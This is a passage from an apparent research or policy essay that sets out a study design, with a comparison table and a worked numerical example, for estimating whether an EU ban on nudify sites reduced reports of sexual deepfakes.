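| Harm | Different adults who report a new sexual deepfake of themselves to a national helpline each month |
| Event | The first month in which at least five of the ten nudify sites most popular before the ban are unreachable from the EU |
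| Period | Six months before the event and six months after, leaving out the Grok surge of January 2026 |
| Comparison series | The same reports in countries with similar earlier trends and no new law |
| Outcomes that should not move | Reports of genuine intimate images shared without consent, and uploads of models of fictional adults |
| Second measure of harm | Victim surveys every six months, using the same questions |
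| Result | A range that includes uncertainty about the trend |

Reports of genuine images control for publicity, as in the proposed study of Civitai's ban. If uploads of fictional characters fall as sharply as deepfakes, something else may have reduced activity on the hubs. The rule for choosing the event also keeps researchers from picking the month with the most impressive result. If access never falls far enough to meet the rule, they should report that the ban couldn't test the effect of losing access.

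This plan would measure the effect of losing nudify sites. Researchers could estimate s for community variants by using the same plan when a hub removes a large group of variants, and counting deepfakes of the people those variants depict.

Suppose reports in the EU fall from 500 to 430 a month after the loss of access. One reasonable set of comparison countries implies that reports would otherwise have risen to 520, so the estimated reduction is 90. Another implies that they would have fallen to 490 anyway, so the estimated reduction is 60. If chance adds an error of 40 either way, the researchers should report that the loss of access prevented between 20 and 130 reports a month.
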